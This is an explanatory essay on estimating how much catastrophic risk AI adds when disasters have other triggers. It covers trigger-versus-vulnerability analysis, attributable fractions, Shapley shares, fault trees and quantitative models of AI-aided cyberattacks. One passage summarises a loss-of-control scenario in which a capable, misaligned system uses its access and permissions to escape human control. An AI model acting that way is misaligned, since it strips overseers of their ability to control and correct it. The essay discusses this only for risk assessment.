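# Attributing catastrophic risk to AI when it is one of many possible triggers

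## What is the difference between a trigger and a vulnerability?

Attributing catastrophic risk to artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating how much of the chance of a disaster comes from AI when the same disaster could happen without it. Banking panics, epidemics, computer break-ins and blackouts are older than today's AI systems. An AI system may start such a disaster or weaken whatever would have contained it. It may also make no difference, or help. The first step in telling these cases apart is to distinguish the trigger, which is the event that sets a disaster off, from the vulnerability, which is the weakness that lets it spread. Economists, accident researchers and students of catastrophic risk all draw this distinction.

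Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), distinguished triggers from vulnerabilities in testimony on 2 September 2010 to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which was examining the causes of the crisis of 2007 to 2009. Bernanke (2010) used "triggers" for the particular events that set off the crisis, and "vulnerabilities" for the structural weaknesses in the financial system and its regulation that spread and enlarged the first shocks. The most prominent trigger was the prospect of losses on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit, once house prices began to fall. More than $1 trillion of these loans was outstanding, but Bernanke pointed out that the world's stock markets fairly often gain or lose as much in a day as had been lost on subprime mortgages up to that time. In *Economic Challenges* (2010), a speech he gave that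 April, he had estimated that the subprime market was probably less than 1 percent of global financial assets.

One of his examples shows how such a small loss did so much damage. On 30 July 2007 IKB, a medium-sized German bank, announced that it needed extraordinary support to meet its obligations. It had set up a separate vehicle called Rhineland, which held a large portfolio of securities and funded them with commercial paper, a short-term debt it had to keep replacing as it fell due. None of the securities was in default, and only some were connected to subprime loans. But buyers of the paper worried about what would happen if the securities lost their credit ratings, and Rhineland could no longer sell it. Investors then pulled back from similar vehicles, even some that probably held no subprime loans, because leaving was easier than finding out what each one owned. In August alone, the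 amount of such paper outstanding in the United States fell by almost $200 billion.

The trigger could also be defined as the whole fall in house prices, which was far larger than the subprime losses. Bernanke considered this in *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (2012). The fall had by then wiped out nearly $7 trillion of paper wealth, but the collapse of internet company shares a few years earlier had destroyed more than $8 trillion, and only a short, mild recession followed, with no major financial instability. He argued that many kinds of investors had shared the losses on shares, whereas the mortgage losses fell heavily on indebted banks, broker-dealers and investment vehicles at the centre of the system, some of which had to sell assets in a hurry. This is the best evidence in his case because it comes close to an experiment: a shock at least as large, without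 that concentration of losses, did much less harm. But it is a single comparison, and the two episodes differed in other ways. We can't use it to work out what fraction of the damage to attribute to the vulnerabilities.

Subprime was not the only trigger either. In June 2007, lending to large, relatively risky companies came to what Bernanke called a "sudden stop". Investment vehicles had funded these loans by issuing securities backed by them. Some of the vehicles that sold commercial paper had bought those securities. When new lending stopped, the prices of existing loans fell slightly, which raised the possibility of downgrades and frightened the same short-term lenders. The likely losses were again too small to threaten the system by themselves.

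What both shocks ran into was a set of weaknesses already in place. Bernanke gave most attention to three of them in the private sector:

- Dependence on short-term funding. Firms outside ordinary banking had no deposit insurance and, in normal times, could not borrow from the Federal Reserve, so they were open to runs. Broker-dealers' debts in one such market, for loans secured on securities, increased by two and a half times in the four years before the crisis.
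- Leverage, meaning a high level of debt relative to a firm's or household's own money. The record here is less tidy than popular accounts suggest. At large US banks the ratio of capital to assets actually rose somewhat between 2001 and 2006, but the quality of the capital fell, so that it could absorb less loss than the accounts implied.
- Weak risk management. Many large firms could not add up their own exposures across the whole company.

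Bernanke also cited failures of regulation, including the Federal Reserve's slowness to deal with abuses in subprime lending. He was not a neutral witness, because the Fed had failed to prevent the crisis, but on this point he was testifying against its interest.

### The terms, and a kitchen fire

Suppose a pan of oil catches fire in one flat of an apartment block. The burning pan is the trigger, the event that sets off a disaster. The residents have kept the fire doors on the stairs wedged open for months. Those open doors are a latent vulnerability, a weakness that exists before the trigger and lets a shock spread or grow. When the fire reaches the stairwell, a draught feeds it and drives it upwards. The draught is an amplifier, something that makes a shock larger or faster once it has begun.

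Vulnerabilities and amplifiers are easy to confuse because an amplifier often works through a vulnerability. A vulnerability can exist for years without harming anyone, while an amplifier acts only once the damage has begun, as a draught through open doors matters only during a fire. In the financial crisis, the vulnerability was dependence on short-term loans secured on securities. The amplifier was the later spiral in which lenders demanded more collateral for each dollar they lent, borrowers sold securities to raise cash, prices fell, and lenders demanded more collateral again.

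A counterfactual is what would have happened if one factor had been absent. Without the pan, there would have been no fire that evening, and with the doors shut, the fire would have stayed in one kitchen. The pan and the open doors therefore each caused the loss of the building, although calculating each one's share is surprisingly awkward. If the block has forty kitchens, some other pan will probably catch fire within ten years, so removing this one hardly changes the chance of a serious fire over that period, while keeping the doors shut reduces it a lot.

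A baseline is the situation we compare a risk with. If the landlord installs a new model of cooker, the sensible comparison is with the old cookers, which also started fires, and not with a building where nobody cooks. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, applies the same reasoning to accidents. They already happen without AI, so AI makes matters worse only if it causes more accidental harm than the systems it replaces. Bales describes two ways this could happen. An AI system might make more mistakes than people do but cost less, so that firms adopt it anyway. Or it might make fewer mistakes with larger consequences, because it runs an interconnected system in which one failure brings down everything.

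### Latent conditions and hazards

Accident researchers had drawn the same distinction well before the financial crisis. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) wrote that disasters such as the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant and the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* arose from many factors, "each one necessary but singly insufficient". The immediate trigger at Chernobyl was that the operators switched off one safety system after another, but the test plan itself had required them to turn off the emergency cooling. Reason also used an industry analysis, which had identified 387 root causes of 180 significant events at nuclear plants, to calculate that operators had initiated only about 8 percent of these causes. Most of the others came from maintenance or managers' decisions. In *Human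 error*, Reason (2000) called the existing weaknesses in a system "latent conditions" and compared errors to mosquitoes, which can be swatted one by one, though it is better to drain the swamp.

He argued for draining the swamp because nobody can foresee every local trigger, whereas people who know a system can look for its latent conditions and repair them beforehand. Bernanke (2013), in *Monitoring the Financial System*, argued similarly that because shocks are inevitable, the authorities should concentrate on vulnerabilities and make banks hold more capital and liquid assets, which help against a range of shocks. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) still follows this approach. It reviews vulnerabilities under four headings (asset valuations, borrowing by businesses and households, leverage in the financial sector, and funding risks) and separately covers near-term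 risks that might interact with them. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* lists AI among the possible shocks that market contacts raised.

Vulnerabilities may not be easier to find than triggers, however. Reason conceded that his idea would be of little use if investigators could identify latent failures only after an accident. Bernanke admitted that neither the Federal Reserve nor economists in general had predicted the crisis, and his account helps to explain why. Most of the vehicles that sold commercial paper were small compared with the banks that sponsored them, so a regulator who tried to close one would have heard, correctly, that it posed no danger to its bank. The danger came from all the vehicles together, and no US agency had enough authority to act on that.

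In research on catastrophic risk the usual words are hazard, vulnerability and exposure. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first published in 2018, borrow the scheme from disaster studies and write it as a product:

Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, and corresponds to the trigger. Vulnerability is the weakness within human systems. Exposure is where the two come into contact. An earthquake threatens a city only if the city is in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions cannot withstand the shaking. Nobody has units for measuring these quantities for the collapse of a civilisation, so the formula is better read as a reminder that all three must be present than as a calculation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a similar formula, common in US national security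 work, that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence.

Liu and colleagues use the scheme to criticise their own field. They argue that researchers on human extinction have mostly catalogued spectacular hazards, although a minor shock can bring down a system that is already weak. They make an exception for hazards so large that no amount of resilience would help, such as a physics experiment that made the region around Earth uninhabitable. The only defence against these is prevention. Some AI scenarios may also be of this type. Liu and colleagues accept that an intelligence beyond the human level might be sufficient to end humanity, but they deny that it would take a system that extreme.

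### Four parts AI can play

AI can be the trigger itself. A faulty AI system that controls hospital equipment might shut the hospital down without anyone intending harm. This fault could not have occurred without the AI system, but the hospital was already vulnerable because it had no backup.

AI can also make triggers more frequent. Bales gives the example of cyberattacks, which language models may help more people carry out, and on a larger scale. The WannaCry attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and more attacks of the same kind would do serious harm even if none was more severe. AI's effect here is on the rate of attacks, so it makes little sense to ask whether it "caused" a given break-in. How much the higher rate matters depends on how many of the extra attempts reach vulnerable systems.

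AI may also create or deepen a vulnerability, which is less visible than a trigger. If many hospitals depended on one AI system, a single failure of that system, whatever its cause, could stop them all. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a broader version, in which smaller disruptions from AI gradually weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse it cannot recover from. That event need not involve AI, and if it didn't, an investigator who looked only at the trigger would wrongly conclude that AI played no part in the disaster.

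Finally, AI can strengthen defence. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI-enhanced surveillance could help catch someone engineering a pandemic. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) treats defence as a separate component of risk by adding "response", the measures that counteract a risk, to hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

One technology can play several of these parts at once. According to Liu and colleagues, surveillance that might stop a pandemic could also serve a totalitarian government, or destabilize deterrence by revealing the location of nuclear weapons that a state had believed safe from attack. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a disaster in which AI is both the vulnerability and the trigger. In its "state of vulnerability", a capable future system already has, or could get, enough access and permissions to escape human control.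 The catalyst is either a malfunction or misalignment, in which the system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anyone who counts only one of the four parts may misjudge how much AI contributes to the risk and, where AI also helps the defenders, perhaps even whether it raises or lowers the risk.

### Why the two are not independent

Bernanke wrote in a footnote to his argument that subprime losses "would not have been nearly so great" without the vulnerabilities. The panic in short-term funding cut lending, which weakened the economy, pushed house prices down further and led more borrowers to default. Total subprime losses are therefore a poor measure of the size of the trigger, because the vulnerabilities caused some of them. The same is true of house prices. Their fall was a trigger in 2007, but Bernanke said in 2012 that he regarded the decline after September 2008 as largely a result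 of the crisis.

Vulnerabilities can also help cause triggers. On Bernanke's account, the same vulnerabilities, together with new financial products, had encouraged lenders to offer easy mortgages to less qualified buyers. This pushed up house prices, and their subsequent fall set off the crisis. Reason found a similar effect in hospitals and factories, where latent conditions such as understaffing and time pressure leave holes in the defences and also provoke the errors that pass through them. Bernanke suggested in 2013 that long periods of calm, without triggers, may also tempt investors to take more risk, so that vulnerabilities build up.

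So whether something is a trigger or a vulnerability depends on the shock and the time, and one cannot measure the two separately and add them up. If an AI coding tool leaves security flaws in a hospital's software, it makes the hospital more vulnerable. If criminals then notice that such hospitals have become easy targets, the tool also leads to more attacks, even though no attacker has used AI. In that case, the hospital would have had fewer flaws and faced fewer attackers without the tool, so an estimate that holds the number of attacks fixed will understate the tool's contribution to the risk.

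## How much of a risk can be assigned to one cause among several?

Epidemiologists have long had to divide responsibility for a disease among several causes, and climate scientists adapted their methods to work out how much greenhouse gases contributed to a particular heatwave. The same arithmetic applies to AI. It starts from two probabilities. Let p1 be the probability of a disaster over some period when the cause is present, and p0 the counterfactual probability, without the cause. The attributable fraction is the share of the risk that would disappear with the cause:

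Attributable fraction = 1 − p0/p1

If the yearly chance of a disaster is 5% with AI and 4% without it, the attributable fraction is 20%.

This number only compares two frequencies. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, worked out what it takes to turn it into a claim about causes. They separate two meanings of the word. A necessary cause is one without which the event would not have happened. A sufficient cause always brings the event about, although the event may also happen for other reasons. This gives three probabilities:

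- The probability of necessary causation is 1 − p0/p1. Given that the cause and the disaster have both occurred, it is the chance that there would have been no disaster without the cause.
- The probability of sufficient causation is 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0). Given that neither has occurred, it is the chance that the cause would have produced the disaster.
- The probability that the cause is both necessary and sufficient is p1 − p0. For AI this is the marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a given AI system and the risk in a stated baseline.

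The probability of necessary causation equals the attributable fraction only under two conditions. First, the cause must be exogenous, which means roughly that nothing that contributes to the disaster also influences whether the cause is present. If the hospitals with the worst-kept networks are also the quickest to buy AI tools, a comparison of hospitals with and without AI will attribute harm to the tools that was really due to the bad networks. Second, the cause must never prevent the disaster. Hannart and colleagues think both conditions are reasonable for greenhouse gases and heatwaves. The second is doubtful for AI, which can also help defenders.

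When only the second condition fails, the three formulas give lower bounds. Suppose AI prevents half of the disasters that would otherwise happen and causes an equal number of new ones. Then p1 equals p0 and the attributable fraction is zero, even though AI was necessary for half of the disasters that occur. Zero is the right figure for deciding whether to do without AI altogether, but not for deciding whether to restrict its dangerous uses while keeping the defensive ones.

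Hannart and colleagues argue that necessity matters more in court and sufficiency more in policy. In their court example, someone fires a gun in an apparently deserted public place and hits a person a kilometre away. The victim would be unhurt without the shot, so the probability of necessity is close to 1. The probability of sufficiency is close to 0, because a shot from that distance had almost no chance of hitting anybody, but this doesn't help the defendant. Courts have other tests for harder cases. Sufficiency matters more to a policymaker who wants fewer shootings, because they need a measure that reliably reduces them.

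The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, and the same paper later qualifies it. A government considering a cut in emissions needs the probability of necessity to judge what the cut would achieve, and the probability of sufficiency to judge the harm from inaction. A government considering restrictions on an AI system needs both probabilities for the same reasons.

The probability of necessity can be far higher than the probability of sufficiency, as it was for the European heatwave of 2003. From the wide ranges that climate models gave, Hannart and colleagues chose a yearly chance of such a summer of 1 in 125 with human emissions and 1 in 1,250 without them. These figures give a probability of necessity of 90% and a probability of sufficiency of 0.7%. They say this is typical of rare events, which often have several necessary causes but seldom a sufficient one. For at least one such summer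 in 200 years, both probabilities are about 80%, assuming a constant climate, which they admit is unrealistic.

### Two triggers and one weakness

A hypothetical payment network is fragile in half of all years. Each year there is a 2% chance of a trigger from AI and, independently, an 8% chance of some other trigger. A disaster requires fragility and at least one trigger.

The chance of at least one trigger in a year is 1 − 0.98 × 0.92, or 9.84%. The network is fragile half the time, so the risk of disaster is 4.92%. Without the AI trigger, the risk would be half of 8%, or 4%. The attributable fraction for AI is therefore 0.92/4.92, or 18.7%. Without the other trigger, the risk would be 1%, so its attributable fraction is 79.7%. Without fragility there would be no disasters, so its attributable fraction is 100%. The three figures add up to about 198%.

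In 10,000 such years we should expect 492 disasters, all in years when the network is fragile. Only the AI trigger occurs in 92 of them, only the other trigger in 392, and both in 8.

The answer also depends on whether "AI" means the possibility of AI triggers or a particular trigger that has occurred. The 18.7% figure compares a world where AI triggers can occur with one where they can't. Suppose instead that an AI trigger has occurred this year and a disaster has followed. The chance of disaster in a year with an AI trigger is 50%, which is the chance that the network is fragile, while p0 is still 4%. The probability that this disaster would not have happened without the AI trigger is therefore 92%. An investigator looking back at the disaster could correctly report 92%, while a planner looking ahead could correctly report 18.7%.

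The length of the period matters too, as it did for the heatwave. If each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one disaster in fifty years is 92% with the AI trigger and 87% without it, and AI's attributable fraction falls to about 5%. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, give the extreme case that smokers and non-smokers all die eventually, so over a long enough period the fraction of deaths attributable to smoking is zero. They avoid the problem by comparing rates (cases per year). On that measure, AI's share in the example stays at about 19% however long the period. Rates suit disasters that can recur. For one that can happen only once, it may be more natural to ask whether it happens before some date, and that date should then appear next to the percentage.

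### Why the shares exceed 100%

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published a model in 1976 that explains the excess. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) introduces it with a light switch. The light needs a working bulb, sound wiring and power as well as the switch, but people think of the switch as the cause because it is usually the last thing to change. In the model, a sufficient cause is a set of conditions, all of them needed, that inevitably produces the effect. Each condition in the set is a component cause. A disease may have several sufficient causes, and one component may belong to more than one of them.

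The payment network has two sufficient causes of disaster, fragility with the AI trigger and fragility with the other trigger. Removing either component of a sufficient cause stops it from being completed. A disaster that needs both components is therefore counted in full in the attributable fraction of each, so adding the fractions counts it twice.

Rothman and Greenland use invented rates of head and neck cancer to show that the shares assigned to separate causes can add up to more than 100%. Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate is 12 cases per 100,000 a year. It would be 3 if they only drank and 4 if they only smoked. Smoking therefore accounts for 75% of their cases and drinking for 67%. The shares overlap because many of the cases need both. The same happens with real data. A large international study of the causes of disease attributed 39.1% of deaths from oesophageal cancer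 to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, and smaller shares to high body mass, a diet low in fruit and chewing tobacco. Lee and Wu calculated that the five shares add up to 115.8%.

The fractions of a risk attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to people's work. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious, since smoking and asbestos can both contribute to the same case, and the sum of the fractions has no upper limit. The 40% estimate may still have been too high for other reasons. Similarly, even if weak software accounts for 90% of the damage from cyberattacks, AI could account for more than 10%.

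A component that belongs to every sufficient cause, as fragility does here, has an attributable fraction of 100%, but this is less informative than it looks. Rothman and Greenland describe a breed of fowl that develops yellow shanks when fed yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will conclude that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible breed and varies the corn, will attribute the trait to diet. The genes and the corn are both necessary, and there is no reasonable way to divide the trait between them. Each farmer has only identified which of the two varied on the farm. Similarly, someone who watches one fragile network for a year will notice the triggers, while someone who compares many networks exposed to the same triggers will notice the fragility.

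A cause also appears stronger when the conditions it combines with are more common. If the network were fragile in only a tenth of years, removing the AI trigger would lower the risk by 0.18 percentage points instead of 0.92. AI's attributable fraction would still be 18.7%, because fragility multiplies the risk from both triggers equally. To judge how much is at stake, we therefore need the absolute risk from all causes as well as the attributable fraction.

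### Shares that add up

Some purposes, such as dividing a bill, require shares that add up to 100%. The usual method is the Shapley value, which was developed in cooperative game theory to split a team's winnings. To calculate it, we introduce the causes one at a time, note how much each adds to the risk, and average each cause's contribution over every possible order.

Three causes can be added in six orders. In the three orders where the AI trigger is added before fragility, it adds nothing, because no disaster is possible without fragility. In the one order where it is added after fragility but before the other trigger, it adds 1 percentage point. In the two orders where it is added last, it adds 0.92 points. The average over all six is 0.47 points, or 9.6% of the total risk. The same procedure gives 40.1% for the other trigger and 50.3% for fragility.

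| Cause | Risk without it | Points saved by removing it | Attributable fraction | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI trigger | 4.00% | 0.92 | 18.7% | 9.6% |
| Other trigger | 1.00% | 3.92 | 79.7% | 40.1% |
| Fragility | 0% | 4.92 | 100% | 50.3% |
| Sum | | 9.76 | 198.4% | 100% |

As *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) sets out, the Shapley value is the only method with four properties. The shares add up to the total risk. A cause that never adds to the risk gets no share. Two causes that always add the same amount get equal shares. If a risk is the sum of two smaller risks, each cause's share of the whole is the sum of its shares in the two. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) applies the idea to the risk factors for stroke under the name "average attributable fraction", which it traces to 1995 work by Eide and Gefeller. *Interpreting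 Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the risk of an extreme event among the actions of many interacting agents.

The Shapley value's attractive properties concern fairness, and a cause's fair share of the risk is different from how much the risk would fall without that cause. AI's Shapley share is 0.47 points, but removing the AI trigger would lower the risk by 0.92 points, almost twice as much. Fragility's share is 2.47 points, but repairing it would lower the risk by 4.92. Using Shapley shares to predict the effect of a ban or a repair would therefore underestimate both.

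Dividing responsibility among several causes takes a judgement about fairness as well as data, and whoever makes that judgement has to defend it. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies different rules to the same measured rates of lung cancer in people exposed to smoking and asbestos. The risk was 0.12% with neither, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. For someone exposed to both, the attributable fractions are 85% for smoking and 79% for asbestos. If the two causes share responsibility equally whenever both played an active part, smoking gets 51.8%, asbestos 45.6% and the person's background risk 2.7%. Averaging over the two possible orders of the causes gives the same split. Under a rule for cases where negligent exposure at work seems more blameworthy than smoking, asbestos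 gets 56 to 57%. Under a rule that reserves more for a person's existing susceptibility, smoking and asbestos get only about 30% each.

Lee and Wu instead leave joint effects undivided and list them separately. They attribute 19.7% of oral cancer deaths among men in Taiwan to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone, 27.1% to the two in combination and 34.7% to neither. The entries add up to 100%, and we can still use them to work out what a remedy would do. Ending betel chewing would prevent the 18.5% and the 27.1%, or 45.6% of the deaths. The method needs strong assumptions, including a stable population and no two sufficient causes being completed at the same moment, and Lee and Wu concede that these are difficult to check. Even so, it seems better than a Shapley share for describing a risk to people who must decide what to do about it. The count of 92, 392 and 8 disasters serves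 the same purpose for the payment network.

### Comparing remedies

Suppose the network's owner can either eliminate the AI trigger or halve fragility, so that the network is fragile in a quarter of years instead of half. Eliminating the trigger lowers the risk by 0.92 points. Halving fragility halves the whole risk, lowering it by 2.46 points. Epidemiologists use the term "potential impact fraction" for the effect of reducing a cause without removing it; *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* applies it to tobacco. Here the potential impact fraction of halving fragility is 50%, compared with 18.7% for eliminating the AI trigger.

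Now let the chance of an AI trigger rise from 2% to 30% a year. The total risk becomes 17.8%. Removing the AI trigger brings it back to 4%, a saving of 13.8 points, while halving fragility saves 8.9. The ranking has reversed, although the network itself has not changed. The two remedies are equal when the AI trigger has a chance of about 8.7% a year, which is the point where AI's attributable fraction reaches 50%. So in this example the case for repairing the weakness first depends on how frequent the AI trigger is. (Which remedy is the better use of money depends on their costs as well.)

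The Shapley shares do not show the reversal. When the AI trigger rises to 30%, AI's share rises from 9.6% to 39.9%, but fragility's share barely changes, from 50.3% to 51.1%, and remains the largest.

How much a measure reduces risk also depends on what has already been done. If the owner halves fragility first, eliminating the AI trigger in the original example reduces the risk by only 0.46 points. The two measures together reduce it by 2.92 points, less than the 3.38 we would get by adding their separate effects. Two reports that each justify one measure can therefore both be correct even though their estimates add up to more than the measures would achieve together.

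All these figures assume that removing one cause leaves the others unchanged. Ferguson and colleagues warn against this assumption for stroke. A better diet also lowers blood pressure, so an estimate that ignores the connection will be biased. They recommend drawing a diagram of which factors influence which others, then simulating the removal of each factor along with its effects on the rest. The correction can be large. Suppose that AI causes some of the network's fragility, and that without AI the network would be fragile in 40% of years instead of 50%. The risk without AI is then 3.2%, and AI's attributable fraction is 35% instead of 18.7%.

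### When removing a cause changes nothing

Both triggers occurred in 8 of the 492 disasters, and either one alone would have been enough to cause each of these 8. This is called overdetermination. The "but for" test counts something as a cause only if the event would not have happened without it, so by this test neither trigger caused these 8 disasters. That is why the attributable fractions of the two triggers add up to 98.4% rather than 100%, even though every disaster had a trigger.

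This gap is tiny with only two triggers, but it grows with their number. If the network has ten independent triggers, each with a 30% chance every year, the risk of disaster is 48.6%. Removing any one trigger lowers the risk by about 0.6 points, so each has an attributable fraction of only 1.2%, and all ten together come to about 12%. Yet without the ten triggers there would be no disasters. Someone who assessed them one by one would dismiss them all. If nine have already been removed, removing the tenth lowers the risk by 15 points, about 25 times as much as removing the first did. A small attributable fraction may therefore mean that a cause is weak, or only that many other causes can trigger the same disaster. In either case, removing that cause alone achieves little, while repairing the fragility reduces the risk from all ten.

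Pre-emption is a related case, in which one cause acts before another can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives an example from the philosopher David Lewis in which two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him. The second sees this and holds back, but would otherwise have fired. The dictator would have died even without the first assassin, so the "but for" test absurdly implies that the first assassin did not cause the death. Lewis's answer was to follow the chain of events. The death depended on the bullet in flight, since the second assassin had already held back by then, and the bullet depended on the first assassin taking aim. No such chain leads from the second assassin to the death. This works for pre-emption, but Lewis set aside cases where both causes run to completion, because he thought people have no clear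 judgement about them.

Statistics can miss much of a cause's role when it pre-empts another cause. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, imagine 100 people with a gene deletion that can contribute to liver cancer, and 100 others identical except that they lack it. After twelve years, 5 people in the first group and 3 in the second have the disease, so the deletion seems to account for 2 of the first group's 5 cases, but it actually contributed to 3. One of those 3 people would have developed the disease within the twelve years anyway, through hepatitis C and alcohol. Gatto and Campbell conclude that the usual measures underestimate the effect of a cause, even in an unbiased study.

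If we want to know how many people would have been free of the disease after twelve years, 2 is the correct answer, but it leaves out the healthy years that the third person lost. Similarly, if an AI trigger brought down a fragile network ten years before another trigger would have, a count of disasters over fifty years might show no effect, even though the owner would have lost ten years in which to repair the network.

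Even with better statistics, we cannot always tell which kind of case we are dealing with. *On the evolution of concepts of causal and preventive interdependence in epidemiology* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) shows this with a group of two people. One falls ill if exposed to either of two causes, and the other only if exposed to both. Either cause alone then makes half the group ill, and both together make everybody ill. A second group, with one person susceptible only to the first cause and the other only to the second, would produce the same figures, but overdetermination and joint action occur only in the first group.

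For rare disasters, even the averages are usually missing. Hannart and colleagues note that climate scientists have no sample of other Earths, so they estimate p0 and p1 by running a climate model with and without the emissions. They typically have 10 to 100 runs, too few to count events that happen once in several hundred years, so they also have to make assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Reliability engineers also use models to calculate importance measures, their counterpart of attributable fractions, for the parts of a plant. An estimate of AI's share in a catastrophe that has never happened will likewise depend on the model used to calculate p0.

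## How does a threat model show what AI adds?

For a disaster that has never happened, analysts have to build p0 and p1 from smaller quantities that somebody can estimate. A threat model is one way to do this. It sets out the steps between a potential attacker and the harm, so that analysts can ask whether AI makes each step easier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, advises companies to specify who the attacker is, which vulnerabilities they exploit, what techniques they use at each stage and how much damage would follow.

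Suppose a criminal group has to complete five steps to shut down a hospital's computers, and each step succeeds half the time. The whole attack then succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI makes one of these steps certain, the figure doubles to about 6%. But if one step already succeeded 95% of the time, making it certain would raise the attack's chance of success by only about a twentieth. How much AI adds therefore depends mostly on whether it helps with the steps where attackers usually fail.

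This chain starts from an attacker, so it leaves out the hospital that loses its computers to a faulty software update. A fault tree works backwards from the disaster to find every combination of events that could produce it. Take the payment network from the previous section, which was fragile in half of all years. The disaster goes at the top, with an AND gate directly below it. An AND gate requires everything under it to be true, so the network must be fragile and there must be a trigger. The trigger has an OR gate below it, which requires only one event, either the AI trigger (2% a year) or some other trigger (8%).

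The tree's minimal cut sets are the smallest sets of events that suffice for the disaster, and are equivalent to Rothman's sufficient causes. This tree has two, each pairing the vulnerability with a single trigger, so the owner can block both by removing the vulnerability but only one by removing a trigger.

### Two measures from nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers have used such trees for decades. *WASH-1400*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, was the first study to systematically use probabilities to assess reactor safety. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an article by the non-profit SaferAI, critics attacked the study's estimates, and the Commission rejected some of its findings in 1979. But the study had also found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor events rather than the catastrophic failures that regulators worried about. The Three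 Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with such events.

Engineers use two ratios to rank the events in a tree. Risk reduction worth is the total risk divided by the risk with an event removed. Risk achievement worth is the risk with the event certain, divided by the total risk. For the payment network, the total risk is 4.92% a year. It falls to 4% without the AI trigger and rises to 50% if the AI trigger is certain, because the network then fails whenever it is fragile.

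| Factor | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|
| AI trigger | 1.23 | 10.2 |
| Other trigger | 4.92 | 10.2 |
| Fragility | Unlimited | 2.0 |

Risk reduction worth contains the same information as the attributable fraction, which is 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%. Risk achievement worth adds that the risk would be ten times as high if the AI trigger became certain, even though AI is a minor cause of disaster today. An owner who looked only at the first column might ignore a trigger that was about to become common.

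The second column can also mislead. Both triggers score 10.2, although one is four times as frequent as the other, because once any trigger is certain, only the fragility matters. The score measures how much the network relies on triggers being rare. It falls as the trigger becomes more likely, so it is not a forecast. If the AI trigger had a 30% chance each year, its risk achievement worth would fall to 2.8 and its risk reduction worth would rise to 4.5.

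### Six steps from a scenario to a sum of money

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts the nuclear approach to AI. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI published both in December 2025.

They began by choosing scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Of the 560 possible combinations, they kept nine, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They preferred common, realistic attacks and kept only those where they expected AI to help noticeably.

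The second step is to break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is divided further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving from one machine to another. The model includes a tactic only if failing at it would defeat the attack, so the tactics are joined by an AND gate. Alternative techniques for the same tactic can be joined by an OR gate.

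Third comes the baseline, which is the risk when attackers have no AI or get no real help from it. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals steal a firm's data, encrypt its systems and demand payment, the baseline is:

10 groups × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The damage consists of $650,000 for recovery and an expected ransom of $165,000, assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Sources disagree widely about these amounts, so Murray and colleagues checked them against reported ransom payments. If all ransomware crews earned as much per person, victims would pay about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that the company Chainalysis reported for 2024. This makes the overall scale plausible but doesn't validate the separate factors, because an overestimate of one could offset an underestimate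 of another. They also gave an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three.

A threshold for AI risk means little without a baseline. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* asks whether companies should act when AI is thought to increase cybercrime by 10%, for example. A 10% increase would be about $10 million a year on the ransomware figures above, but far more for all cybercrime.

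The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI system can do. The researchers examined more than 20 sets of test tasks and selected two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Neither tests the ability to deceive an employee. Lacking a better indicator, the researchers used Cybench, which includes cryptography puzzles, to predict the size of ransoms, although they concede that the two may be barely related.

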